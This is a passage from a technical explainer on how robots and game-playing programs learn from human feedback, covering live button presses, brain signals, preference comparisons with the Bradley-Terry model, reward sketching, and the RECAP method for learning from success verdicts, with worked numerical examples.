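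A large network normally needs far more examples than a person can provide in a few minutes. The researchers therefore trained most of it in advance on images from random play, without human feedback. This part learned to compress two game screens, a total of 51,200 pixel values, into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct the screens. The researchers then used the presses to train only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input.

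Deep TAMER also stored every press in a replay buffer and made an extra update from it every 10 steps. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, and people gave feedback about once every 25 steps. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 presses.

The researchers assumed that reactions could take from 0.2 to 4 seconds. With this window, a press at 10.0 seconds refers to the period from 6.0 to 9.8 seconds. If the action changed at 9.5 seconds and the earlier action had lasted since before 6.0, the earlier action gets 92% of the weight and the new one 8%, instead of half each. A long window is less likely to miss the action the person meant, but it also includes more actions they did not mean. The designer's guess about reaction times can therefore change what the program learns from the same press.

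Nine people trained the program for 15 minutes each, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the program outscored its trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine ended up with a program that played better than they did. This is evidence that people can teach a skill they don't have, as long as they can recognise it. The original TAMER, whose linear model could not handle raw pixels, learned nothing useful in the same time.

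*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) made a similar change to COACH and tested it in the video game Minecraft, again without a robot.

Bowling offers only four actions, so the program can easily predict the reward for each. The laundry robot has to set twelve joint angles. Even with only three settings per joint, it would have to compare 531,441 combinations for every command. Knox and colleagues mention a version of TAMER for continuous actions, which trains a separate policy to produce them, but the problem of judging 50 commands a second would remain.

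### Turning live scores into comparisons

If trainers' standards drift, scores from different parts of a session are hard to combine. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) therefore compares only scores that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. Its data came from an earlier project, GUIDE, in which 50 people each watched programs learn three video games and rated them continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen did not use a physical robot and leave robotics to future work.

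The method takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers five seconds, and compares every pair. It marks the clip with the higher score as better, or records a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. The window then moves forward by one score. Ten minutes of rating produces about 1,200 scores and more than 10,000 different comparisons. A reward model learns from the comparisons and continues to train the program after the person has left.

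Ji and Chen found that similar clips from the same person often had very different scores. Drifting standards could cause this, but so could careless rating. Their results do support the short window, since the trained programs performed worse without it.

The method helped most when the ratings were good. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, it beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure-search game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had the 50 models vote on every comparison. This version did best overall, and in two games it beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

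The vote took more than eight hours of human attention, because 50 people each spent ten minutes rating a different program as it learned. This matters more for robots, where it would mean 50 separate training sessions, all with resets.

### Feedback without a button

Error potentials, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up, could free the trainer's hands. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a neural network estimates the probability p that a two-second brain recording contains an error potential. The reward is

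r = 1 − p

so it is high when the person seems not to have noticed a mistake. The learner combines this reward with points for completing the task and penalties for hitting obstacles. It also uses a replay buffer.

A simulated robot arm had to move a can past obstacles to a target. The researchers replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm itself. For most of these people, the network recognised error potentials with 70% to 90% accuracy.

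In the last third of training, the simulated arm succeeded in 39% of its test attempts when it learned from brain signals, and in 54% with a detailed hand-written reward. It never succeeded with a sparse reward for completing the task. The researchers call the brain-signal result comparable to the hand-written reward, but that overstates it, given the 15-point gap. Results also varied widely between runs. The experiment suggests that a robot can learn from feedback this noisy, but it can't show whether people would produce useful signals during the hours they would have to spend wearing electrodes and watching a clumsy arm practise.

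*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) applied the same idea to a seven-joint arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with brain signals than with a sparse reward, but its final success rate depended on how much weight the researchers gave the signals.

Another way to reduce button presses is to learn from what people do anyway. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas with a physical robot that passed them ingredients. Participants could press buttons to judge the robot, but the program also learned from their own actions. When a person chose one action, the program treated this as a sign that they preferred it to the others available at that moment. This assumes that the same preferences should guide both the person and the robot.

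In simulations, combining button presses with the person's actions gave better estimates of their preferences than either source alone. Tests with the physical robot showed a similar trend. Live feedback is practical here because the robot's decisions are large and slow, such as which ingredient to pick up, and because the person is already there to make a pizza.

### Live approval and later methods

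Nexi and the TurtleBot both moved on wheels, had at most five actions and learned from a researcher who knew the method. Recent work on physical robot arms often uses takeovers instead, which give the robot more information than a button press. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) credits the HIL-SERL system with strong results on dexterous tasks after it added live takeovers to training from a replay buffer. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats takeovers as evidence of what the person prefers and reports strong results on three tasks with a physical Franka arm.

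With takeovers, a person still has to watch the robot. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) criticizes takeovers for requiring "constant vigilance" and proposes an automatic replacement. People can also take over too late, a problem that *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) addresses. Live approval is still useful when a person can see that a movement is bad but can't demonstrate a better one. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that an expert can then use it to remove bad examples from the training data.

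| Method | Who must watch | When | What the system learns | How it handles delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | A trainer | While the robot or program acts | A model of the person's reward, which directly determines the next action | Spreads each press over recent actions |
| COACH | A trainer | While the robot acts | A policy | Shifts each press back by a fixed time and gives fading credit to older actions |
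| Pref-GUIDE | One or more raters | During the first minutes of training | A reward model, which then trains a policy | Compares only scores given within five seconds, with no added correction for reaction time |
| Brain signals | A person wearing electrodes | While the robot acts | A policy, from estimated errors and task rewards | Uses two-second recordings aligned with the event |
| Comparisons of recordings | A rater, who need not be near the robot | After the attempts | A reward model, which then trains a policy | Lets the rater pause and replay |
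| One verdict per attempt | Someone who can check the result | At the end of each attempt | A value function and a policy | Uses the value function to trace the result back to earlier actions |
| Takeovers | An operator ready to take control | Throughout each attempt | A policy, from corrections and the robot's own attempts | Records corrections as they happen, but can miss the start of a mistake |

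## How can people judge recorded attempts instead of live movement?

A robot can record its attempts on video for people to judge later. The laundry robot could fold shirts all morning, and someone could compare the recordings after lunch, even from another city. Several people can share the judging, and the robot doesn't have to wait for their answers because the reward model can score new attempts in the meantime. Someone still has to put the shirts back in the basket, but that person no longer has to rate the folding.

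Judges usually pick the better of two clips instead of scoring each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them, especially when judging simulated robots.

### From choices to rewards

The formula that turns choices into rewards is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every recording has a hidden score r, and that a person's choice between recordings A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

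P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), so people should prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

Nobody knows the scores at the start. A neural network guesses them, and training reduces this loss for each comparison:

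loss = −log P(the recording that the person chose)

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The less probable the choice was under the model, the larger the correction. The model assigns B a probability of 27%, so choosing B moves the scores nearly three times as far as choosing A.

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. If the clips people prefer often show flat sleeves, the network can fit their choices by giving higher rewards to the moments when the sleeves are flat. After enough comparisons, the network can supply a reward for each of the 10,000 commands in a shirt attempt.

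People sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%. When someone gives a wrong answer about two clips whose scores differ by 10, this limit reduces the loss from 10, which is enough to distort the model, to about 3.

### Learning to do a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. While the policy practised, a program picked pairs of clips from its attempts and sent them to a person, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to judge each pair. On the robot tasks, after 700 comparisons, or roughly 35 to 60 minutes of work, the policy usually performed nearly as well as one trained on the task's true reward. The researchers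 did only one training run per task with feedback from real people.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula. They made the 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model was trained only on early behaviour, and the policy later exploited its errors. In the game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A laboratory therefore needs people available to judge new attempts until training ends.

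This method saves human time but not robot time, because the simulated robots learned with an on-policy algorithm similar to PPO. Later researchers kept the comparisons but replaced the algorithm.

### Choosing which recordings to compare

A thousand recordings make 499,500 possible pairs, and comparing most of them would improve the reward model very little. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes the choice of pairs as a key part of learning from preferences. Choosing which pairs people compare is called *active querying*.

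Suppose a program must learn whether the laundry robot's owner cares mostly about speed or neatness. Asking the owner to compare two folds won't help if one is both faster and neater, since either kind of owner would prefer it. The owner's choice between a fast, crumpled fold and a slow, neat one would show which matters more. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues based a rule called volume removal on this idea. It picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists later rules that pick questions to get the most informative answer or to try to avoid the worst mistake.

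Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule: they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that clip A wins, either answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 50%, they may simply agree that the clips are equally good. On some tasks this rule did worse than picking pairs at random, so active querying does not always reduce the number of answers needed.

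### Drawing a progress curve

A person can give more feedback on a recording by drawing a curve of the robot's progress. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind used this method with a robot arm that lifted and stacked objects in a basket. The judge moved through a 20-second recording and drew a curve from 0 to 1 to show how close the robot was to finishing, keeping the top of the scale for moments when it had succeeded. One person could mark hundreds of frames a minute. Each recording has 200 steps, so a single curve shows which moment was closer to success in up to 19,900 pairs.

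Judges largely agreed about which moments in a recording were better, but one might score a moment 0.5 and another 0.7. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the order of the moments. Where the judge's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another, the predicted reward had to be at least 0.1 higher. The model also learned to separate successful moments from the rest.

For the stacking task, people sketched 1,201 recordings. The reward model then scored an archive of about 37,900 recordings, including attempts at other tasks and random movements. A policy learned from this archive without using the robot. In ten trials with familiar objects, the robot stacked one block on another 60% of the time and lifted a block 80% of the time. With objects it had never seen, the rates were 40% and 50%. It also lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 attempts. Scoring the whole archive was worthwhile,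 because policies that learned only from recordings of their own task failed almost every test.

Early reward models sometimes gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, and the policies learned to exploit this. The researchers sketched the recordings in which it happened and retrained, usually two or three times. They warn that sketching suits tasks with visible progress, but not repetitive ones such as walking or those where speed matters. A progress curve for folding a shirt would show when the robot had folded a sleeve but not whether it had taken too long.

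### Comparisons while the robot practises alone

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), Balsells, Torne and colleagues also removed the manual resets. They left a small wheeled robot in a living room, where it practised driving around obstacles to a goal and then back to the start. Workers recruited online looked at pairs of situations the robot had reached and picked the one closer to the goal. Over eight hours, 40 people gave 453 answers, about one a minute. For a second task, in which a robot arm pushed a bowl, 22 people gave 200 answers in an hour. Both robots started from about ten demonstrations and learned their tasks.

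These researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to convert the answers into an estimated distance to the goal, instead of using them as a reward as Christiano and colleagues did. The robot then chose a place to practise reaching, and was more likely to choose places closer to the goal. A second model excluded places that the robot probably couldn't reach from where it was.

The policy learned by imitating the robot's own trips. If the robot set out for the door and ended up at the sofa, the recording became an example of how to get to the sofa. This makes the system tolerant of careless judges, because even if a wrong answer sends the robot to a useless place, the policy still learns how to get there. Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised exploration can be unsafe. Their robots also relied on a carefully tuned vision system to locate objects, and folded cloth would be much harder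 to describe that way than the position of a bowl.

### Judging one quality at a time

Choosing the better of two long recordings can be difficult. Suppose a robot putting toast on a plate uses a spatula but drops the toast in one recording, and in the other picks the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. Torne and colleagues found that people's overall choices in such cases were ambiguous and noisy. Their Freeform Preference Learning method asks people to compare the recordings separately on each quality, such as speed or hygiene, and lets them name the qualities in their own words.

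The reward model is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It receives a recording and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately:

P(A preferred to B on speed) = sigmoid(r(A, speed) − r(B, speed))

Because the quality is part of the question, the model can learn that "fast" and "efficient" mean nearly the same thing. The scores then train the policy in a loop:

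1. The reward model scores every recording on a chosen list of qualities.
2. The program converts each score into its distance from the average, so +1.2 for speed means 1.2 standard deviations faster than average.
3. It adds the scores to the written instruction for that recording, for example "fold the shorts, fast: 1.2, smooth: 1.2".
4. A vision-language-action model learns to produce the recorded actions when it receives that instruction.
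5. The researchers ask for high scores, the robot makes new attempts, and people compare those too.

Bad attempts are useful because the policy learns them as examples of low-scoring behavior. If the robot folds one pair of shorts quickly but badly and another slowly but well, it can learn about speed from the first and neatness from the second.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a physical arm, running 20 trials per method. The table gives the success rates. The single-choice column shows the version that received about as many answers as the new method or, for the shorts task, at least as much labelling time.

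| Task | Imitating all demonstrations | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | One overall choice per pair | A choice for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a requested bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

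The average is 38 percentage points above the next best method, but the cube task inflates the gap. That task tests whether the robot can place a cube in whichever of three bowls is requested. The other methods had no way to receive the request, so they placed the cube almost at random. Without the cube task, the gap is still large, at 73% to 40%.

In the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of recordings and gave about 1,477 judgements, five per pair. They used 41 different labels for their criteria, many of them synonyms, and the researchers trained the policy on five qualities. This task is the clearest test of letting people choose their own criteria, because the paper's appendix lists fixed criteria for the other three tasks. The results for those three are stronger evidence for judging each criterion separately than for letting people word their own.

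Separate judgements were also about 1.85 times faster per answer, because a person watches the videos once and then answers several questions. But a pair with five answers still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. The extra time is worthwhile when robot time is scarce, because the method makes better use of each recording.

One of the other methods in the table also used success labels, in its case to choose which of the robot's own attempts to imitate. It averaged 37%. The researchers tested a more elaborate method only in simulation. It was based on the one Amin and colleagues used for laundry, and it trains a value function on success, failure and elapsed time. The simulated robot had to put a loaf of bread and then a can into the right containers without dropping them. The new method succeeded 84% of the time, and the value-function method 17%. The demonstrations contained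 few complete successes, so the success labels provided little information, but people who judged recordings could still credit a robot that placed the bread correctly and then dropped the can.

However, training on single overall choices reached 79% on the same task. Over three training runs, the standard errors were 9 points for the new method and 6 for single choices, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons work better than success labels, but not that judging separate qualities works better than making one overall choice. This version of the reward model also had a fixed output for each quality and didn't process language.

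The success rate also depended on how the policy used the scores. It fell from 84% to 18% when the researchers averaged the scores for all the qualities, which lost the detail in the feedback, and used the average to decide how strongly to imitate each recording.

### What a video leaves out

A video shows a gripper closing on a shirt but not how hard it pulls. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in simulation, where the standard rewards penalise large motor forces. They removed the penalty because a person watching the clips couldn't see those forces.

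In *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues had a robot arm peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a knife. A sensor between the arm and the knife measured force 500 times a second, and the policy received these measurements along with the camera images. A single expert judged the force's effect by looking at the peel.

The expert gave each peel an overall score from 0 to 9 and also put its thickness in one of six categories every half second. These are scores, not comparisons. With one judge and a fixed set of rules, the differences in scale that troubled Cabi and colleagues don't arise. For apples, the researchers usually combined the two judgements like this:

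reward = 0.85 × thickness reward + 0.15 × overall reward

A stretch of ideal thickness earns a thickness reward of 1, and an overall score of 6 counts as 0.6, so the combined reward is 0.94. If the peel is slightly too thick, the thickness reward drops to 0.8 and the combined reward to 0.77. The reward model learned to predict the combined reward from features of the images and force readings. It could therefore associate a certain pressure with a bad peel, even though the expert never judged the pressure.

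After this training, success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. Each result came from only five trials, so the potato improvement is a single extra success. Training on the overall scores alone reduced success on apples to zero. The half-second thickness labels were probably essential, since one score for a whole peel doesn't show where the knife went too deep.

The study offers less evidence about the force sensor. Before the reward training, a potato-peeling policy succeeded in three of five trials without force readings and four of five with them. Lin and colleagues didn't report results for a reward model without force readings. Their approach also depends on the force leaving a visible mark. Too much pressure makes a peel thick, but a robot can strain a seam or its own gearbox without the camera showing it. To prevent such damage, engineers would need to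 measure the force and set a limit themselves.

The reward model may receive even less information than the judge. In the experiments by Torne and colleagues, it received images of 128 by 128 pixels from about 20 moments in each attempt, so a brief collision could fall between two of those moments.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

A comparison shows which recording a person prefers but not why. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can predict every choice correctly by scoring red boxes higher. Such a model will then score a small red box above a large blue one.

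They tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red. A reward model that learned from camera images predicted 83% of choices correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 17% after the researchers swapped them. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had learned the wrong rule.

Their remedy is to ask for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and another network turns the recording into a list of the same length, φ. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

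part explained by the reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

remainder = φ − part explained by the reason

Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the first part. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from the remainder to be the same for both recordings, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice.

The reason isn't enough on its own. The language model is never shown the cubes, so with only one task, the network could still link the words "the cube is larger" to the colour red. Hwang and colleagues trained on several tasks together, including some where the larger cube was blue, so that only size fitted the reason in every task. With four tasks and camera images, accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap was 96% with the stricter version and 53% without reasons.

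Collecting more comparisons is a poor substitute for collecting reasons. In tests that used the positions and other properties of the objects instead of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task brought only small gains. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy after the swap to 78%, from 54% for ordinary comparisons on a single task. A program generated all the choices and reasons, though, and real people may give vague or wrong reasons. A laboratory that has already noticed the problem can simply record some attempts with large blue boxes.

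People can also say in words how an attempt should change, which is called *comparative language feedback*. Hwang and colleagues describe 2024 work by Yang and colleagues in which a program learned to represent movements and phrases such as "move farther from the stove" in the same space. The phrase then gives a direction for improvement, and the person needs to watch only one recording. Torne and colleagues point out that such methods still combine everything into a single score.

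### Judges who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a fast fold and 30 prefer a careful one. The best fit gives the fast fold a score 0.85 higher, since sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.7. A policy that maximises the score will then fold fast every time, even for the 30 people who prefer a careful fold.

Training a separate policy for each person would avoid this, but each person provides few labels, and the manufacturer would have to test every policy. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups with similar tastes and trains one policy per group. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups. The people label short recordings as good or bad, and the program alternates between two steps:

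1. It puts each person in the group whose reward model best predicts that person's labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels. Everyone else's labels also count, but with a small weight, so that a group of two or three people doesn't end up with a model based on a handful of labels.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, who labelled 50 or 100 recordings each. With three or five groups, the users were more satisfied on average than with one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The least satisfied 30% also did better. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

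Kim and colleagues tested PREC only with simulated users and robots. The users all judged movements by the same three qualities, including stability and energy use, and differed only in how much weight they gave each one. Real users may care about other qualities, and their preferences may not fall into a few distinct groups. The researchers plan to test PREC with real preferences and physical robots.

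Judging each quality separately could also help when people disagree. Two people who disagree about whether speed matters more than neatness will usually agree about which fold was faster, so they could share one reward model and one policy, and each could ask for the scores they want. The cube experiment by Torne and colleagues shows that one policy can follow different requests on a physical robot, though choosing between three bowls is much simpler than balancing speed against neatness.

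## How does a robot learn from old data and one verdict per attempt?

A person can judge an attempt a success or failure in a moment, much faster than they can draw a progress curve or compare two recordings on five qualities. But the verdict on a folded shirt covers up to 10,000 commands, and a laboratory can often run only a few hundred attempts. The training method has to identify which movements led to each verdict and learn as much as possible from every recording.

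### How a final reward travels backwards

Many off-policy methods learn a *Q-function*, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from action a in situation s. Training repeatedly picks a stored step from the replay buffer and moves the estimate for that step towards a target:

target = reward + γ × Q(next situation, the action the current policy would take there)

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. After the last step nothing follows, so the target is just the reward.

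Suppose a robot plugs in a cable with three actions: it lifts the plug, lines it up with the port and pushes. A person labels the attempt a success, so the last action gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each round of updates moves them to their targets.

| | Lift | Line up | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
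| After round 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In round 2, the target for lining up is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In round 3, the target for lifting is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot made only one attempt, and the computer calculated every update from the recording. Real training moves each estimate only part of the way to its target and picks recorded steps at random, so it needs many more updates, but none of them requires the robot to move.

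The same updates can join parts of different attempts. Suppose that in one recording the robot lifts the plug well but misses the port, and in another it lifts the plug clumsily but recovers and pushes it in. If both recordings pass through roughly the same position in front of the port, the success of the second raises the value of that position, which raises the estimate for the good lift in the first. The robot can learn to combine the good lift with the good push, although it has never done both in one attempt.

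Long attempts are harder to learn from. Every estimate in the table depends on the one to its right, so an error in one spreads to the earlier ones. Discounting also shrinks the reward with each step back. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 a hundred steps earlier and less than 0.0001 a thousand steps earlier, so it would barely affect the estimates for the first movements of a shirt attempt.

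### Why old recordings stay useful

A stored step consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. If the plug caught on the housing last week because the robot pushed it two millimetres too far to the left, the same push would still make it catch, however much the policy has changed since. The update uses the current policy only to determine what the robot would do in the next situation, and the program can compute that for a situation recorded last week.

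The reward is the part of the stored data that can go out of date. Suppose a reward model gives a bunched sleeve 0.8 on Monday, then gives the same sleeve 0.2 after training on fifty more comparisons. The buffer still contains the 0.8, so the Q-function learns from contradictory rewards for the same movement. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by training on-policy, which doesn't reuse old data.

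Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the old attempts and corrected their rewards. Their method has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. A simulated robot explores without any feedback and earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those already in its buffer.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns from the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.
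3. The program uses the new reward model to recalculate the reward of every step in the buffer.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains on the whole buffer while the robot collects more attempts.

The recalculation takes no human or robot time. It considerably improved performance in a test with a simulated four-legged robot. With 1,400 comparisons, the method performed as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as the same off-policy algorithm trained with the true reward. A PPO version of the method by Christiano and colleagues did worse than PPO with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

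In those tests, a program with access to the true reward gave the feedback. Lee and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by making 50 comparisons themselves. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar backflip, though nobody ran the two under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues did not use a physical robot, on which the exploration in step 1 could be dangerous.

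### Actions missing from the data

The value of an untried action is still a guess. Suppose the cable robot has never pushed with more than 5 newtons. The network will estimate the value of a 20-newton push anyway, and that estimate might be 1.3, although no attempt can earn more than 1. The policy will then prefer this push, and because the update uses the policy's choice of next action, the false 1.3 will raise the estimated values of the earlier steps, lining up and lifting, just as a real reward would.

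One remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Amin and colleagues cite a standard result for the best policy under such a restriction:

new probability of an action ∝ its probability in the data × e^(advantage / β)

Here β sets how closely the policy must follow the data. Suppose two ways of gripping a sleeve are equally common in the recordings and have advantages of +1 and −1. With β = 1, the new policy uses the better grip 88% of the time. With β = 4, that falls to 62%. A grip that never occurs in the data still has zero probability, no matter how high its estimated advantage is.

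The other remedy is to collect more data. If the robot tries the 20-newton push and bends the connector, the failure enters the buffer and the estimate drops. This corrects exactly the mistakes that the policy would act on, but each correction requires a real failure. Methods that learn during practice therefore tend to combine both remedies by allowing small departures from known behaviour and recording what happens.

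### How RECAP turns a verdict into a label for each movement

The laundry robot described by Amin and colleagues learned with a method called RECAP, which Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. It doesn't use a Q-function. A round of training goes like this:

1. The robots make a batch of attempts. A person marks each one as a success or a failure, and in some of them an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
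2. The program turns the verdict into the rewards described earlier, with a point lost for each step and a large penalty for failure.
3. A value function learns to predict the return, in effect a countdown of the steps left, from the camera images and the instruction.
4. The program compares the value at each moment with the value 50 steps later to get the advantage, and labels the action as positive or negative.
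5. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.
6. When the robot works, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

For example, suppose the value function expects 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 30. The advantage is

−50 + (−30) − (−100) = +20

because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50.

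This lets RECAP find a mistake that causes trouble only later. In a blog post about the method, Amin and colleagues describe a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the coffee, at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. Once the value function has learned from enough attempts that this grip leads to trouble, it predicts a worse outcome at the moment of the grip, and the grip receives the negative label.

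The value function learns from the actual outcome of each attempt. If a successful attempt took another 740 steps from some moment, the target for that moment is 740. The target doesn't depend on other estimates, so their errors can't affect it. The disadvantage is that the predictions describe the mixture of people and older policies that produced the data. If older policies needed 100 steps to finish a half-folded shirt and the newest needs 60, the prediction will be somewhere in between. The value estimate is therefore not off-policy in the way a Q-function is, although the policy trains on all past data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function would be better in principle, but they found their version simple and very reliable.

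The researchers usually set the advantage threshold for a positive label so that about 40% of a round's data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to about 10%, because training on the demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow. A movement with an advantage of +20 could therefore still be labeled negative if most other movements did better. Human corrections are always labeled positive, because the researchers assume that experts correct well.

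Giving the policy a positive label changes how the robot behaves. Suppose the robot grabbed a crumpled sleeve by the hem in 60% of the recordings and by the cuff in 40%, and that 20% of the hem grabs and 70% of the cuff grabs earned a positive label. For every 100 recordings, there are then 12 positive hem grabs and 28 positive cuff grabs. A policy that has learned this pattern and receives the positive label will grab the cuff 70% of the time, compared with 40% in the recordings.

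The program leaves out the label in 30% of the training examples, so the policy also learns how the robot behaves on average. When the robot is working, the researchers can exaggerate the difference between the labelled and the average behaviour. In the sleeve example, doubling the label's effect would raise the share of cuff grabs to 89%. Too much exaggeration makes the robot move too aggressively. Since the policy only reproduces recorded kinds of action, it stays fairly close to the data without a separate penalty.

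### What RECAP achieved

For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly made the robot faster. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, ended up 50% higher than at the start. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round consisted of 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second.

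On the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding a wide range of clothes, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the number of failures. The baseline was the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of the task, so the gain came from the practice data, not from a better starting model.

Another experiment tested whether binary verdicts alone, again without corrections, could remove one fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that binary verdicts can fix a specific mistake, though it took 1,200 attempts with a single shirt laid out in the same way.

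The researchers also trained the robot with two other methods, using the data that RECAP had collected for T-shirts and shorts. One was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot folded slowly. The other was a version of PPO, which was stable only with a very tight limit on how much each update could change the policy, and performed poorly under that limit. RECAP had by far the highest throughput of the three, which shows that it makes better use of a fixed collection of recordings. The comparison didn't test PPO with fresh attempts after every update, which is how PPO was designed to be used.

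People still labelled the attempts, gave the corrections and put the shirts and boxes back. Some reviews wrongly say that a model did the labelling. The value function scores individual movements, but it learned to do so from human verdicts. The robot also explores very little by itself. It finds new ways to do a task only through random variation in its movements or when an operator shows it one.

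### Practising only the hardest part

RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters on whole tasks. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a faster method for when a robot does most of a task well but struggles with a few seconds of it, such as getting the tip of a screwdriver onto a tiny screw. The large model stays unchanged, and two small networks learn from its output while the robot practises.

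The large model's internal description of a scene is too big for a small network to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to compress it into a single list of numbers, the *RL token*, from which another network could reconstruct the original. One of the small networks is a Q-function that takes the token, the robot's joint or gripper positions and a possible action. The other is a policy that takes the movement proposed by the large model and edits it. It learns to minimise

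−Q(situation, action) + β × (distance between the action and the proposal)²

The first term favors actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps them near the proposal. The researchers hid the proposal from the policy in half of the training examples, because the policy could otherwise learn just to copy it. They also trained two Q-functions and used the lower estimate in each target to guard against overestimates.

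An action here is a run of ten commands. A quick Ethernet attempt of 66 commands therefore contains about seven decisions, and the final reward has to be propagated back through only that many steps. The program also stores overlapping runs that start at every other command, so one second of movement provides 25 training examples.

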